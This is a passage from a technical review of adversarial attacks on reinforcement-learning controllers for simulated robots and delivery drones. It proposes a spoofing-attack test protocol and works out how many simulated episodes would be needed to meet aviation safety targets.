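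On simulated robots, the learned adversary did more harm than any of the five other attacks in the comparison, which included random noise. These are average rewards for two of the four robots:

| Robot and controller | Accurate data | Random noise | Strongest other attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, plain PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 4,986 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
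| Walker2d, plain PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, smoothness penalty | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |

If the plain Ant controller had been tested only with random noise, it would have seemed almost unaffected. The learned adversary made the robot walk in the wrong direction, and the strongest of the other attacks made it nearly stop. The controllers with the smoothness penalty did much better than plain PPO under the learned adversary, but they still earned less reward than under any other attack.

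Attacks based on the critic's gradient were among the least informative. For the Walker2d controller with the smoothness penalty, the average reward under such an attack was 4,875, slightly higher than with accurate data. Training on critic-based attacks was also unreliable. Under the strongest attack on each controller, the controllers trained this way scored 291 on the Hopper robot, compared with 636 for plain PPO, and 733 on Walker2d, compared with 1,086. They did better than plain PPO on the other two robots.

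Zongo and colleagues also use a critic's gradient to generate their false observations, so testing whether their two penalties prevent the same weakness requires a stronger attack.

Memory alone did not make the robots robust. Under the strongest attack on the Ant task, a PPO controller with memory scored −513, while one that also had a smoothness penalty and trained against a learned adversary scored 3,765. The single-drone policies described earlier have no memory, so they can't use this kind of protection.

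### Newer tests

Learned attacks have become more common and more demanding in later work. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* points out that training a policy and an adversary alternately takes about twice as many simulator interactions. A thorough test needs many more adversaries than training does.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each controller against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one defence often produced a weak attacker against another. Researchers who tune an attacker on a plain controller and reuse its settings on their own method may therefore overstate how robust their method is, even if they train a new attacker each time.

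The number of test flights has also grown. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains separate attackers for each controller and runs every attack for 1,000 episodes, 50 for each of 20 random seeds. It reports each controller's lowest return across three families of attack.

Picking the worst of many attackers tends to exaggerate its effect. If 2,328 attackers were all equally strong, the lowest average would fall about 3.5 standard errors below the true value by chance. Testers should therefore choose the worst attacker on one set of episodes and measure its effect on another.

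Defences can also reduce performance when there is no attack. In the benchmark *RoAd-RL* (2026), several defences reduced performance more than the attacks they were meant to stop. One controller for simulated motorway driving withstood most attacks without a defence, but performed much worse once a defence altered its observations. A fair test for aircraft therefore has to include flights with accurate data and report delays as well as near misses.

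### A test for persistent spoofing

None of these newer tests involves air traffic, and their attackers can usually change every input freely from one step to the next. A spoofer has less freedom but can maintain an error for minutes. A suitable test would train an attacker under a spoofer's limits:

1. Freeze the whole defence, including any policy selector, detector or safety filter, and treat it as part of the simulator.
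2. At each step, give the attacker the true positions of the traffic, the current false offsets and the contents of any memory the defence has.
3. Let the attacker choose how each offset changes, within limits on its size, speed and acceleration. Every aircraft that receives a spoofed drone's broadcast gets the same false position.
4. Reward the attacker when two drones come within 100 m of each other in reality, with a smaller reward for bringing them closer to that distance.
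5. Train many attackers against each defence, with different settings and random seeds, and test the most harmful one on new episodes.

The third step requires the attacker to plan ahead. Panda and colleagues let the false offset change at a rate of at most 1.2, presumably in metres per second. At that rate, a 60 m offset takes about 50 seconds to build up, and a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 1 km in that time. For the full offset to be in place when two drones reach a crossing point, the attacker must start while each is still 1 km away. If the routes cross at right angles, the drones are then about 1.4 km apart, far beyond the 500 m at which drones in the BlueSky tests detect each other. At that distance the false position has no effect on how they avoid each other, so an attacker who looks only one step ahead has no reason to begin.

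These limits also make the attacker easier to train. A complete traffic picture in the BlueSky tests has 36 numbers, but an attacker who spoofs one drone's horizontal position controls only two. The attacker should be able to spoof some drones and not others, because shifting them all by the same amount leaves their relative positions correct.

The fourth step keeps the test focused on safety. Panda and Guo's reward depends mostly on the length of the route, so an attacker trained to reduce that reward might learn to delay the drone without causing a conflict. Using true separation also means that every defence is scored on the same measure, whatever reward its designers used in training.

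The comparison should include the nominal policy, a policy trained with ordinary position noise and an action-robust policy, with equal effort put into attacking each. It should also include constant bias and preset drift as checks on the learned attackers. If either does more harm than the learned attackers, those attackers were poorly trained, and their failure is not evidence of a good defence.

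### What 100 episodes can rule out

Suppose a defence passes this test without a single NMAC in 100 independent episodes. If the true probability of an episode with an NMAC is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

The test is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an NMAC in up to 3% of episodes. If 1,000 episodes produced no NMACs, this upper limit would fall to 0.3%. In general, when no NMACs occur, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of episodes.

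Comparing two good defences takes even more episodes. If one has an NMAC in 2% of episodes and the other in 1%, a test needs about 2,300 episodes per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated flights with one trained policy also do not measure how often training fails. If researchers train a single policy and it performs well, the same formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of training runs that fail. The limit falls to 26% with ten runs, all successful, and to 13% with 21.

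The 2021 study of learned adversaries trained 21 controllers for each method and reported the one with the median robustness. This prevents a lucky run from deciding the comparison, but up to half of the controllers may have been less robust than the one reported, so an operator would need to test the specific network it intends to use.

### Comparison with an aviation safety target

When certifying airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) use a target of about one in a billion flight hours for catastrophic failures. Delivery drones carry no passengers, so their target may be looser, but the airliner figure gives a sense of scale.

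Comparing it with the simulations requires converting episodes into flight hours. At 20 m/s, a drone takes about 500 seconds to fly one of the 10 km routes in BlueSky. If each episode has about 65 drones, as in the later study of that airspace, it contains roughly 9 flight hours, and a hundred episodes contain roughly 900.

If an episode never has more than one NMAC, seeing none in 100 episodes puts an upper limit on the NMAC rate of one per 300 flight hours. Lowering that limit to one per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without an NMAC, or about 330 million episodes.

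That treats every NMAC as a catastrophe, which is too strict because most near misses are not collisions. Suppose two drones at the same height collide only if their centres pass within 2 m of each other, and every passing distance up to 100 m is equally likely. Then 2% of NMACs are collisions. Counting each collision once, the required number of episodes falls to about 6.7 million, which is still 67,000 times the number in the published tests.

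| Requirement | Episodes needed without an NMAC |
|---|---|
| One NMAC per billion flight hours | 330 million |
| One collision per billion flight hours, if 2% of NMACs are collisions | 6.7 million |
| One collision per million flight hours, if 2% of NMACs are collisions | 6,700 |

The last row uses an invented target a thousand times looser than the airliner figure. A simulator could test this target, but even that would take 67 times as many episodes as were run in the studies.

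All three rows apply to flights under attack. If attackers affected only one flight hour in 10,000 and drones never collided otherwise, the number of attacked episodes needed would be 10,000 times smaller. But a spoofer chooses when and where to attack, and may attack more often after succeeding, so an operator cannot treat the frequency of attacks as a fixed failure rate.

Importance sampling could reduce the number of episodes needed by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each one less weight in the average. If a traffic pattern normally occurs in one episode in 1,000 but appears in half of the simulated ones, each simulated case gets a weight of 0.002. Andam and colleagues use the same principle to train robust controllers, and warn that the weights can become very large or shrink to almost nothing when the two sets of conditions differ too much. The estimate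 may then depend on a few flights.

### What more simulation cannot settle

Running more episodes reduces uncertainty about what happens in the simulator, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors. Zongo and colleagues assume that all broadcasts arrive at the same time, and leave out delays, lost messages and the irregular timing of Remote ID. If late messages make a policy brake too late, simulations without delays will not reveal the problem, however many episodes are run.

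Flight tests could check some of these assumptions. Onboard software could add a false offset to the receiver's output before it reaches the controller, so the tests would not have to transmit counterfeit signals. These tests would use real communications, wind and braking, but would not show how a receiver reacts to a spoofer. Virtual traffic could replace the other drones in the most dangerous encounters. A few hundred flights could show whether the simulator predicts true separation and braking distances correctly, but they could not demonstrate a very low collision rate.

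The three studies compared here report only simulations. Even a successful flight test would not be enough to put such a controller into service. Wing and colleagues found in 2025 that US regulations gave operators no basis for relying on automation to keep aircraft apart.
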